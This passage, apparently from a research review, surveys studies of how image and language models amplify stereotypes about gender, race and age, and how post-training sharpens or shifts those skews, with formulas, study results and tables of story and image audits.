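Captions differ from requests in other ways as well. Training captions with the word "president" often referred to heads of companies or associations, while a request for "the face of a president" mostly produced national leaders. Seshadri and colleagues therefore also selected the captions whose wording was closest to each request. Each step toward a fairer comparison reduced the apparent amplification:

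| Training captions used for comparison | Average amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Any caption that named the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions that did not mention gender | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the request | 6.76 |
| Captions worded most like the request that did not mention gender | 4.35 |

The reverse approach, using the original training captions as requests, gave a lower average of 0.68 points. That figure is misleadingly low because many captions specified the gender. Among captions that did not mention gender, the average was 2.05 points.

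Some amplification remains unexplained, and it depends heavily on the wording of the request. With the closest captions, it was 1.11 points for "a photo of the face of" a worker but 8.72 for "a portrait photo of" one. Stable Diffusion also processes requests with a part of CLIP whose training data are not public, so some bias could enter there. Mode collapse, in which a model gives its most likely kind of answer far more often than the data warrant, can also widen a skew, as can training on pictures that earlier models made.

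Seshadri and colleagues offer a different explanation for the skew, but its effect on users is largely the same. People usually ask for "a mechanic" and get pictures more skewed than the training collection as a whole, even if the model has learned its captions faithfully. The work also suggests that adding pictures of women labeled "female mechanic" might do little to change the results of requests that don't mention gender. They recommend that developers consider rewriting captions to resemble the requests people make.

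Text models show a similar gap between data and output. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) studied OLMo 7B, a language model trained on a public dataset called Dolma. They counted gendered words in sentences that named any of 220 occupations. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones, and the most female was "homemaker", at 85% female. On average, the split between male and female words was 25 percentage points away from even in the data and 35 points away in the base model's text.

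Some of those 10 points may come from the way Thaler and colleagues measured the skew. Unlike Seshadri and colleagues, they did not match the training sentences to their requests. They also counted words in single sentences of the training data but classified whole passages of the model's output, discarding any that mentioned both genders. The direction of the skew is more certain than the amount of amplification. The base model's output followed the data closely across different requests, and changing how it randomly sampled words made little difference.

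### When language models pick up stereotypes

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 published checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training, from several families of open models. The tests used paired sentences from two collections, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. In one pair, the first sentence says Italy is known for being full of "lazy" people and the second says "diligent" people. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, adjusted for length, so a model with no preference should score about 50%.

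In the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has about a billion weights, bias scores rose most sharply during the first 6.82% of pretraining and then stayed fairly stable. The CrowS-Pairs score was 46% before training, 54% after 5,000 training steps and 58% after 20,000.

On this test, the change in a model's score during training is better evidence of what it learned than the score itself. The untrained model had learned nothing about any group, yet it scored 46% overall and only 21% on the pairs about religion. The paired sentences must therefore differ in ways unrelated to stereotypes, perhaps in spelling or remaining effects of length. After 20,000 steps the religion score had risen to 41%. Someone who compared that number with 50% would conclude that the model resisted religious stereotypes, although training had pushed it toward them.

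Yahia and colleagues also tested whether these preferences followed the training text. They measured the association between two words u and v with pointwise mutual information:

PMI(u, v) = log₂[P(u, v) / (P(u)P(v))]

P(u) and P(v) are the frequencies of the two words, and P(u, v) is how often they appear within 40 words of each other. PMI is 0 if the words appear together as often as chance would predict, and 3 if they appear together eight times as often as that. For each test item, Yahia and colleagues took the PMI of the stereotyped wording, such as "Italy" and "lazy", and subtracted the PMI of the anti-stereotyped wording, such as "Italy" and "diligent".

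They then compared this difference with the model's preference, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. There was no positive correlation at the start of training, but there was a consistent one from step 2,000 onward, on both tests and in both of the model families they examined this way. The model tended to prefer the stereotype in sentences whose stereotyped wording had more support in the training text.

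This supports the weaker part of Resnik's argument well. Yahia and colleagues also point out that bias scores rise with general language ability, with a correlation of 0.90 between CrowS-Pairs scores and a measure of word prediction. This correlation is less informative, because any two things that grow quickly early in training and then level off will be correlated. The PMI analysis avoids this problem by comparing different sentences at the same point in training.

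Chance had a small effect on overall bias scores. Yahia and colleagues compared ten versions of a smaller model, Pythia 410M, that differed only in the random seed, a number that controls the random choices made in training. The ten models' overall CrowS-Pairs scores stayed within 3.94 percentage points of one another. Scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44 points, but that category has only 72 pairs, so the difference is just 14 pairs. No seed was reliably the least biased, so a developer could not reduce bias by choosing a particular seed.

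Changing the training data tests more directly whether it causes the skew. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that had the same design but were trained on different mixtures of text. Removing text from the discussion site Reddit brought gender scores closer to 50% on both StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, but it moved race scores on the two tests in opposite directions. Mixing two large web collections in different proportions gave StereoSet scores between 61.0% and 63.5%, with no steady trend. Keeping only the documents that a quality filter ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for one collection and lowered it by 1.85 points for another.

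Some of these differences could be due to chance, since changing only the seed in the smaller model moved scores by about a point. The results are similar enough to suggest that large web collections contain much the same stereotypes, so choosing between them does not help much. The data could still matter, because these mixtures varied in their sources and general quality, and a collection built specifically to contain fewer stereotypes might have a larger effect.

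The tests measure only which of two prepared sentences a model rates as more probable, and a model may write something different when it answers freely. Yahia and colleagues also tried a question-answering test, but early checkpoints often failed to give a valid answer, and some models favored a particular answer letter. None of the models had more than 13 billion weights, far fewer than the largest models have.

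### When the data misrepresent the world

Many occupational skews partly reflect the real workforce, where most nurses, for example, are women. Age is a clearer test of whether published material distorts reality, because census figures show no systematic age difference between working men and women in the US. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sources including Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, and found that women appeared younger than men in every collection.

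The pattern also held for celebrities with known birth dates, so it did not depend on guesses about age. In pictures from the film database IMDb, the women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men. Those pictures may be accurate about celebrities, because of how people are hired and promoted in film and television. The distortion arises when people or models generalize from them to everyone else.

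Census comparisons suggest that the distortion goes beyond celebrities. In production and service industries, working women were older than working men in every census year that Guilbeault and colleagues examined, but Google's pictures showed men as older. Across occupations, the tendency to show men as older was slightly stronger in jobs with higher status or pay.

Nine language models contained the same association between men and older age. In GPT-2 Large, an earlier OpenAI model, the more strongly a word for a kind of person was associated with men, the more strongly it was associated with older age, with a correlation of 0.87.

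Guilbeault and colleagues then asked ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) to write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations. In most requests they supplied a name, choosing male and female names similar in popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. The women in the résumés were on average 1.6 years younger and had 0.92 years less relevant experience than men in the same occupations. When the model chose the names, the men were still 1.3 years older.

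When Guilbeault and colleagues asked ChatGPT to score the résumés from 1 to 100, it tended to give older applicants higher scores, and age helped men more than women. Ten extra years added only about 0.4 points more to a man's score than to a woman's. The pattern favored older men, but young women scored higher than young men.

The age gap in the résumés matches the distortion in online media, but this does not prove that the gap came from there. OpenAI does not publish GPT-4o mini's training data, so nobody outside the company can trace the gap to its sources as Girrbach and colleagues did with LAION-400M. The model also went through post-training, which could have widened or narrowed the gap.

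## How later training changes the skew: comparisons of models before and after post-training

Post-training can widen, narrow or reverse a skew that a model learned from its pretraining data. To find out which, researchers compare a base model with the assistant made from it. Many companies release only the finished assistant, so most of the evidence comes from small open models. The OLMo models are the most useful because their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes copies from each stage of training.

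Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on sample answers, followed by training on raters' preferences between pairs of answers. One method for this second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a reward model to predict the ratings and then trains the main model to give answers that score well. Another, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the main model on the pairs themselves. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually comes last and rewards correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as math problems.

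### How a mild lean becomes a near-certainty

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the change to the raters. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so they may prefer the more typical of two equally good answers. Zhang and colleagues express this by splitting the reward for an answer y into two parts:

r(y) = u(y) + α ln P(y)

Here u(y) is how useful the answer really is, and P(y) is the probability that the base model would give it, used as a measure of how typical it is. The number α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text.

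RLHF looks for new probabilities Q that earn a high average reward without moving too far from the base model. It maximizes

(average of r(y) under Q) − β × KL(Q‖P)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the penalty for moving away. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities required to sum to 1, gives the solution

Q(y) ∝ P(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Substituting the two-part reward turns the typicality term into another power of P(y), because exp((α/β) ln P(y)) is P(y) raised to the power α/β. The result is

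Q(y) ∝ P(y)^γ × exp(u(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If raters have any preference for typical text, γ is greater than 1. Among equally useful answers, the last factor is the same and cancels out, so the trained model's probabilities are the base model's probabilities raised to the power γ and rescaled to sum to 1.

Suppose a base model makes the doctor in a story a man 70% of the time and a woman 30% of the time, and raters find the two versions equally good. Raising these shares to a power of 2 gives 0.49 and 0.09, which rescale to 84% and 16%. A power of 4 gives 97% and 3%. Each story is as plausible as before, but at a power of 4 almost none of the doctors are women. The stronger skew is also easier to detect by repeating the request. To get evidence of 20 to 1 against an even split, a user would need about 36 answers at 70/30 but only five or six at 97/3, by the formula given earlier.

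To check that raters have this preference, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness scores from a public set of human ratings. Raters tended to call the more typical answer more helpful, and the estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model measured typicality. This is good evidence that α is positive, although equally correct answers can differ in other ways, such as clarity. The power γ for a real assistant can't be calculated from this estimate alone, because the estimate used the average log probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer, and γ also depends on the developer's choice of β.

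The doctor example is also simplified, because the formula applies to complete answers, not social groups. Suppose the 70% consists of seven different stories about male doctors, each with a probability of 10%, and the 30% is a single story about a woman. Squaring gives each of the seven stories 0.01, or 0.07 in total, and the woman's story 0.09, so 56% of the answers would then be about a woman. Sharpening favors the most typical single answer, which doesn't have to come from the most common group.

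### Models that can describe a split but not produce it

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested an extreme form of this problem. They instructed GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and sent the request 200 times. It answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time, so it was using the percentages, but only to pick the more likely option. When they asked it to describe the distribution in one reply, it gave 70% and 30%.

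The model had similar trouble with ordinary random choices. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it picked 42 78% of the time. When Jang and colleagues ruled out 42, it picked 37 in 52% of its replies.

The same thing happened with opinions. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer survey questions as people of a given race, sex, age, education, income and party, a method some social scientists use in place of real respondents. They ran each of 100 person-question combinations 50 times, and in 57 combinations the answer never changed. Real people who share those characteristics disagree with one another, so the simulated groups look more uniform than the groups they represent. Across 100 questions, the pooled answers had an average total variation distance of 0.46 from the real survey results. Asking the model once to estimate the whole distribution of opinion cut the distance to 0.22.

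Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, hardly helps. A model computes a score for each possible next token, divides the scores by the temperature T, and converts them to probabilities. The odds of A over B are therefore

odds = exp((score of A − score of B)/T)

For the 70/30 request, GPT-4o's scores differed by 14.75. At the usual temperature of 1, that gives odds of about 2.5 million to 1. At 2, the highest temperature OpenAI's interface allows, the odds are still about 1,600 to 1. Odds of 7 to 3 would take a temperature of about 17, which would also make all other word choices nearly random and turn longer answers into nonsense. Milder sharpening is easier to undo. For example, in one-word answers, a temperature of 2 would turn an 84/16 split back into 70/30.

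Zhang and colleagues' remedy, called Verbalized Sampling, uses a model's ability to describe the range of answers it could give. A user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. In creative writing, this produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests did. When the task was to name US states, direct requests kept producing California and Texas, but the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet stated were close to each state's frequency in a large collection of web text.

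This remedy restores variety but does not remove bias. If 70% of the base model's doctors were men and 97% of the assistant's were, Verbalized Sampling could at best be expected to bring the assistant back to 70%. The user also has to choose at random from the list. In a similar test, Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for 20 draws at once and found that the proportions were nearly right but the order was almost the same every time. Someone who always took the first item would therefore keep getting the same answer.

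The newer GPT-5.4 collapses less completely than GPT-4o. On the 70/30 request, it gave its more common answer 77% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer every time.

### Which stages narrow the answers

Jang and colleagues tested whether post-training causes the problem by giving five target distributions to three base models and to the assistants made from them. The table shows the average total variation distance from the targets, where 0 is a perfect match.

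| Model | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models also missed their targets, but the average distance from the target grew after post-training in all three families. In OLMo 2 it grew at every stage, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. Llama's assistant did better than its base model on a 70/30 target, coming within 0.02 of it.

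Part of these gaps could come from how Jang and colleagues prompted the models. Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so each received three worked examples, while the assistants received none. A further experiment removed this difference by keeping the request fixed. Jang and colleagues calculated how post-training had changed each of a model's weights, then added a fraction or a multiple of that change to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the distance was 0.198 with none of the change, 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125% of it. Additional pretraining, mostly on computer code, had no such effect, so the cause seems to be the kind of training rather than the amount.

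A preference for typical text cannot be the whole explanation, because Mistral's assistant went through SFT without RLHF. SFT trains a model to imitate sample answers, which can also narrow its range of answers. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that when each request comes with one sample answer, the model does best on the SFT objective by giving that answer all the probability.

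The source of the sample answers also seems to matter. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared three versions of OLMo 3 built from the same base model, measuring how much 16 answers to each request differed in meaning. The Think version, which learned from samples written by only two other AI models, lost 62% of the base model's diversity at SFT. The Instruct version, which learned from a wider range of samples, lost 38% at SFT and another 23 percentage points at DPO. The third version, which skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning, kept 93%.

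In creative writing, a judge model preferred stories by the Think and Instruct versions to the base model's more than 97% of the time. But 16 stories from the base model amounted to about 6.9 distinct stories, compared with about 2.6 for the trained versions. The trained versions used a more varied vocabulary, which makes the narrower range of content harder to spot, and a user who reads only one story sees the improvement but not the narrowing.

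### Models that vary too much

Post-training does not have to narrow a model. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same request match:

C = Σ p(x)²

The sum is over all possible answers x. For a 70/30 split, C is 0.49 + 0.09, or 0.58. Dividing the model's C by the human C gives a collision ratio, which is above 1 if the model's answers match each other more often than people's answers do, and below 1 if they match less often. If people split 70/30 and the model splits 97/3, the ratio is about 1.6.

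Skobelev and colleagues tested four small assistants on questions from three large opinion surveys. Three of the assistants started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. For programming problems, the researchers measured how similar the programs were instead of counting exact matches. Those ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied programs than people did. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on enough human answers, the ratios moved toward 1 from both above and below.

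They also proved that the gap between the two values of C is at most the square root of KL(P‖Q), where P is now the distribution of human answers and Q is the model's. So if a model has learned the human distribution well, the variety of its answers must be close to that of human answers.

This is a strong objection to the idea that collapse is inherent in fine-tuning or in language models. It is compatible with the findings of Jang and colleagues, because the training was different. Skobelev and colleagues trained models to reproduce the answers that many people gave, while developers usually train assistants toward an answer that raters prefer. A ratio of 1 would not show that a model is unbiased, because C is the same whether 70% of the model's doctors are women or 70% are men.

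### What happens to the direction of the skew

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked four successive versions of OLMo 3 to write stories about workers in 15 occupations. For half of the 19,200 stories, the request did not mention gender, and a classifier identified the gender the model chose.

Compared with the base model, the odds that the character was a woman were 2.31 times as high after SFT, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after RLVR. Odds 3.14 times as high would raise the share of women among an occupation's characters from 50% to 76%, but only from 5% to 14%. In all but the most male-dominated occupations, every version showed a higher share of women than the US workforce has. Carpenters and mechanics remained the least likely to be women.

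Post-training changed the overall share of women but left occupational stereotypes largely in place. Gadhia and colleagues cite earlier work by Thaler's group, which found that instruction tuning of the first OLMo model also made representation more even but preserved the stereotypes.

The cause of the shift is unclear. In the SFT data, female words appeared only 7.7% more often than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men, so simple counts would not have predicted the change. The base model had to be given the opening of a first-person account to continue, and this difference in prompting could explain some of the gap between it and the later versions. It could not explain the further rise from SFT to RLVR, since those versions received the same instructions.

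When the request did state the gender, post-training increased the variety of stories about men more than that of stories about women. After each stage, stories about men were 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations more varied in content than the base model's. Stories about women gained 0.27 standard deviations after SFT and showed no clear gain after the later stages. This reversed the order in the base model, whose stories about women were slightly more varied than its stories about men.

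The overall increase in variety seems to contradict Karouzos and colleagues, who found a large loss in the same family of models. Both teams measured how far apart answers were in meaning, but they used different tasks and settings. The special request for the base model may again explain part of the difference, though neither team tested this.

Other comparisons suggest that post-training leaves much of the pattern intact. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) scored the expertise that models expressed when a request mentioned a demographic group and an occupation. Instruction tuning generally raised the scores but usually left the groups in nearly the same order. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) located units in an OLMo 3 model that were linked to biased answers. Across eight copies saved during post-training, these units stayed in much the same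 layers. This is weaker evidence, because units can stay in place while their influence on the answers changes, and because the comparison did not include the base model. Still, persistence would not be surprising, because Yahia and colleagues found that stereotyped preferences formed early in pretraining.

### Signs of stereotypes behind acceptable answers

Some assistants write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the length of that text may reveal associations that the answer does not. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026) adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into paired categories and usually respond faster when the pairs fit common stereotypes.

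In one of their ten tests, Lee and Lai told a model to assign men's names to "career" and women's names to "family", and then gave it a name such as Steve. In a second condition, they reversed the rule. The rule determined the correct answer in both conditions, so the answers could not show a preference. Instead, they counted the tokens the model generated before answering.

OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average when the rule went against the usual association. DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 8B also used more in most tests. But in the tests about race and gender, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more tokens for the stereotypical pairs. *When AI Hesitates* (Lai, 2026) compares the extra tokens to the extra time people need for a harder question.

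The result shows that an association can affect how a model processes a request even when the answer is what the user asked for, but not that the model would treat anyone unfairly. All five models also used more tokens to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, so the measure responds to unexpected pairings in general. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) warns against assuming that these tokens resemble the steps of human thought. Lee and Lai found that the content of the reasoning did not readily explain the differences in its length.

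Post-training may explain why the models differed, but Lee and Lai had no base models to compare them with. The refusals are the clearest sign of post-training, and nearly all of them came in the tests about race. The rule went against the stereotype in 85% of o3-mini's refusals, but matched it in 84% of Claude's.

Reasoning can also reduce bias in the answers. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that letting models reason first lowered their scores on implicit bias tests by up to 91% in some settings, although the effect varied with the model and the kind of bias. This is consistent with Lee and Lai's result, since a model may write more when a request goes against a stereotype, and the extra writing may help make its answer less stereotyped.

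### How one model can become both more and less stereotyped

The formula from Zhang and colleagues helps explain why post-training can preserve, sharpen and reverse a skew at once. For a choice between two answers, it becomes

new odds = (old odds)^γ × exp(Δ/β)

where Δ is how much more useful raters find the first answer than the second, apart from how typical it is. The power γ exaggerates the existing lean. The second factor moves the odds toward whatever raters prefer, and it can be large even if their preference is slight. With a β of 0.05, a reward difference of only 0.1 multiplies the odds by 7.4, enough to turn an even split into 88/12.

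In an invented example, a base model writes 60% of doctors and 95% of carpenters as men. Post-training squares the odds, and a mild preference for stories about women multiplies the odds of a woman by four. The share of men falls to 36% among doctors but rises to 99% among carpenters. One researcher could correctly report that the model now favors women, and another that it has become more stereotyped. The formula does not cover SFT, but the example shows why a change in the overall share of women reveals little about the gap between occupations.

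A third way to measure bias is to compare answers to users whose names suggest different groups. On that measure, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning reduced bias in its own models. Bias can fall on this measure even as stories about doctors become more skewed, because a model that writes about a male doctor for every user treats users with different names equally but still leaves women out of the stories.

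Dierking and colleagues showed that training can reverse a lean. They trained three models toward one side of disagreements about cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, even where they had first leaned the other way. Further training also made them worse at taking the opposite side when explicitly asked to, mostly because they could no longer recognize which answer matched the request. The training was deliberately one-sided, so ordinary assistants may lose much less of this ability. Where the loss does occur, a user who notices a skew may not be able to correct it by asking. Extra training in recognizing both sides restored much of the ability and left the models' default answers mostly unchanged.

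## Counting who appears when the request leaves identity open: stories and images

An open-request count shows whom a model depicts when the user doesn't specify gender, race or age. A researcher sends a request such as "a photo of a judge" many times, starting a new conversation each time so that one answer cannot influence the next. People or software then label who appears in each answer, and the researcher compares each group's share with a reference distribution such as census figures. The result is usually a table of percentages, though *GLEaN* (2026) blends more than 1,000 pictures from one request into a single portrait.

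### Talking animals

Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, counted the gender of talking animals in stories written by six language models released in 2024 and 2025. They suspected that developers had adjusted their models for stories about doctors or flight attendants, but not for stories about bears. Talking animals are also common in children's books, and parents now use AI to write such stories.

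Finkley and colleagues gave each model the opening of a story, in which an animal says a trip somewhere is necessary and then gets there, and asked for up to three sentences to complete it. Only the animal (a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit) and the destination (a farm, kitchen, river or store) varied. They ran every combination 50 times at each of two or three temperature settings, producing 23,800 stories.

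To find the animal's gender, they used software that works out which character each pronoun refers to, since "she" might refer to a farmer the bear meets. When they checked 200 stories by hand, the software had found every female animal, but a fifth of the animals it labeled female were not. The study may therefore slightly overstate the number of female animals.

Walsh and a team of journalists had already gathered two sets of human data for comparison for The Pudding's *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025). One covered more than 800 animals in about 300 popular children's books. For the other, about 1,300 people completed nearly the same story as the models did.

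| Source of the stories | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female | Males per female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 3.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 130 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 37 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 36 |
| All six models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 19 |
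| Survey participants | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 3 |
| Children's books | 2.6% | 66.1% | 31.3% | 2 |

Finkley and colleagues calculate that the models were six times less likely than people to make the animal female. They compared all the models' stories with human stories from a survey, which were all set at a river. In the models' river stories, 2.8% of the animals were female and 31.6% were male. Female animals were therefore about a fifth as common as in the human stories, and male animals were also somewhat less common. The survey participants were volunteers from The Pudding's readership, and more of them were women than men, so they do not represent the general public.

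People and models both often left the animal's gender unstated, but the models did so far more for some species than others. They used neutral wording for 96% of birds and 82% of cats, while 67% of dogs and 62% of bears were male. Birds and cats are among the few animals that lean female in children's books. GPT-5.1 had the sharpest divide, with neutral wording for 99% of birds and male pronouns for more than 77% of dogs, bears, pigs, rabbits and mice. In effect, the animals that human authors most often call "she" became "it", and most of the others became "he". Only eight of the 3,400 bears (0.2%) were female, compared with 11% in the survey.

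In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh suggests that companies use neutral wording to avoid gender bias and have nearly erased female animals as a result. This is plausible but untested. English speakers often call animals "it" anyway, and the study did not include base models, which could have shown whether post-training made neutral wording more common. If neutral wording caused the imbalance, the models that use it most should have the most lopsided male-to-female ratios. Mistral's model fits that pattern, but OLMo 3 used neutral wording the most and came closest to the human ratio.

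People can also disagree about whether neutral wording is itself harmful. A story that calls a bird "it" leaves out boys as much as girls. Finkley and colleagues answer that readers still meet some gendered characters, nearly all of them male. They would prefer models to spread characters more evenly among genders, with neutral characters as one option.

### Workers with names

GPT-4o wrote 14 male animals for every female one, but it mostly writes women when the character has a job. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) asked ten models for the opening of a story about a worker in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation. Women typically made up 65% to more than 80% of a model's characters. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five.

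The request may explain part of the contrast with the animal stories. Chen and colleagues asked for the main character's full name, and few full names are gender-neutral, so the models could not leave the character's gender unstated as easily as they could a bear's.

The order of the occupations still followed stereotypes. Chen and colleagues ranked the jobs by their share of male characters and compared this ranking with two others, one based on the US workforce and one on people's ratings of how male each job seems. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau:

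τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs of occupations that two rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders (this simple version ignores ties). All ten models agreed more closely with the ratings than with the workforce. For the 27-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 2, τ was 0.72 for the ratings and 0.62 for the workforce, so about 86% and 81% of pairs were in the same order. For GPT-4o, τ was 0.57 and 0.54, or about 78% and 77% of pairs. The models clearly kept the usual order of jobs, but the evidence that they follow perceptions more than reality is weaker, because the difference is sometimes tiny.

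Chen and colleagues attribute the large share of women to post-training, because the older GPT-2 XL wrote about men in 82% of its stories. Gadhia and colleagues' comparison of successive versions of OLMo 3 is better evidence, since GPT-2 XL differs from newer models in many ways besides post-training. The lean toward women also depends on the task. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) found a strong male lean in short stories from every model but one when the request specified no character traits.

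### Who gets which role

A count of who appears in stories may not show how the stories treat them. For *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) collected 500,000 short stories by sending each of 100 requests 1,000 times to each of five models from 2023, including ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4 and Claude 2.0. Half the requests described people as equals, such as two Americans on a date, and the other half put one character in a stronger position, such as a "star student" who mentors a "struggling student".

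Most characters had only a first name, so Shieh and colleagues estimated race from the records of 27 million Florida voters. In those records, 74.9% of people named Sarah are white, so each Sarah in a story added 0.749 to the count of white characters and smaller fractions to the counts for other groups. They then divided each group's share of the characters by its share of the US population. A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal.

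In the stories about equals, between 71% and 84% of characters were white, depending on the model and the setting. The typical ratios for other racial groups ranged from 0.22 to 0.66. Less than 0.5% of characters had non-binary pronouns in every model except ChatGPT 3.5. Couples other than a man and a woman appeared in less than 3% of the romantic stories.

When the request included an unequal relationship, people from minority groups appeared much more often, but usually in the weaker role. The table shows how many times four names appeared in the classroom stories.

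| Name | Stories about equals | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |

For the unequal stories, Shieh and colleagues divided a group's share of the weaker roles by its share of the stronger ones. By this measure, Maria was 37 times as likely to struggle as to excel. An auditor who counted only the names might have concluded that Latino students were well represented. In one story by Claude 2.0, Maria has just moved from Mexico, and John has to tutor her in Spanish, her native language. A reader might notice something odd about that story alone, but a story in which Maria needs help with algebra would seem ordinary.

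The largest ratios need cautious reading because they depend heavily on very small denominators. Shieh and colleagues report a ratio above 1,300 for Latino boys in Claude 2.0's classroom stories. Twelve more star students named Juan would halve that name's ratio of 184 but barely change the stories as a whole. Models also reuse certain names often, which can produce large ratios in either direction. "Amari", a name that mostly belongs to Black people in the Florida records, appeared as a star student 1,251 times, all in PaLM 2's stories, and as a struggling student only twice.

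### Traits that appear together, in ten languages

In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) tested 23 newer models for links between traits, asking each for stories of about 200 words in ten languages. Each request set one trait of the main character, such as religion or income level, and one of 36 situations, such as a job interview. It left 18 other kinds of trait open. The 79 possible trait values and 36 situations produced 2,844 stories per model in each language, or about 650,000 in total.

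Three language models extracted the traits that each story gave its character. Le Jeune and colleagues then calculated how much more common a trait b became when the request specified a trait a:

lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b)

If 5% of all characters worked in finance but 15% of Jewish characters did, the lift would be 3. The researchers kept associations that had a lift of at least 2 and remained statistically significant after correcting for the large number of comparisons. That left 1,580, many of them harmless, such as the link between old age and retirement.

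In a survey, 247 people in the UK rated the associations from 1 to 5, and those with a median rating of at least 4 were counted as harmful. About 15% of the models' associations met this standard, with between 20 and 45 per model. Twelve of the 23 models gave Jewish characters financial jobs disproportionately often, and all 23 gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts disproportionately often. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models, so switching to another company's model would not reliably avoid them. Choosing a larger or more capable model would not reliably avoid them either.

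Recent models do almost perfectly on BBQ, a common multiple-choice test of bias. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.7%. The stories show that a high score on such a test does not rule out stereotypes in free writing. Lift does not measure how often readers would meet each stereotype, because a rise from 1% of characters to 2% gives the same lift as a rise from 40% to 80%.

The language of the request also mattered. About half of the harmful associations a model produced appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. In English, for example, models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated. An audit in English alone would miss many of the associations. The raters were all in the UK and about 90% of them were white, so they may have overlooked stereotypes that people elsewhere would recognize.

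Le Jeune and colleagues also found that telling the models to avoid stereotypes reduced the number of harmful associations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters made little difference.

### Pictures of people at work

In an early analysis of AI images in 2023, Dina Bass and Leonardo Nicoletti of Bloomberg News used Stable Diffusion to generate more than 5,000 pictures for seven high-paying and seven low-paying jobs, and also tried words related to crime. They described the results in Marketplace's *Is AI more biased than humans?* (2023). Men with lighter skin dominated the high-paying jobs. Women and people with darker skin appeared more often in the low-paying jobs, and people with darker skin appeared more often with the crime words. Women made up only about 3% of the generated judges, compared with 34% of US judges. Bass pointed out that this comparison was imperfect because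 the model was trained on pictures from around the world.

More recent results are less uniform. In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) used five models to generate 21,140 pictures of 151 occupations from requests in English and German. The table shows the share of women across all five models.

| Type of job | English requests | German requests |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and maintenance | 14% | 30% |
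| Technical and engineering | 26% | 34% |
| Business and management | 37% | 40% |
| Service and hospitality | 49% | 45% |
| Administrative and office | 56% | 47% |
| Healthcare and social services | 72% | 59% |

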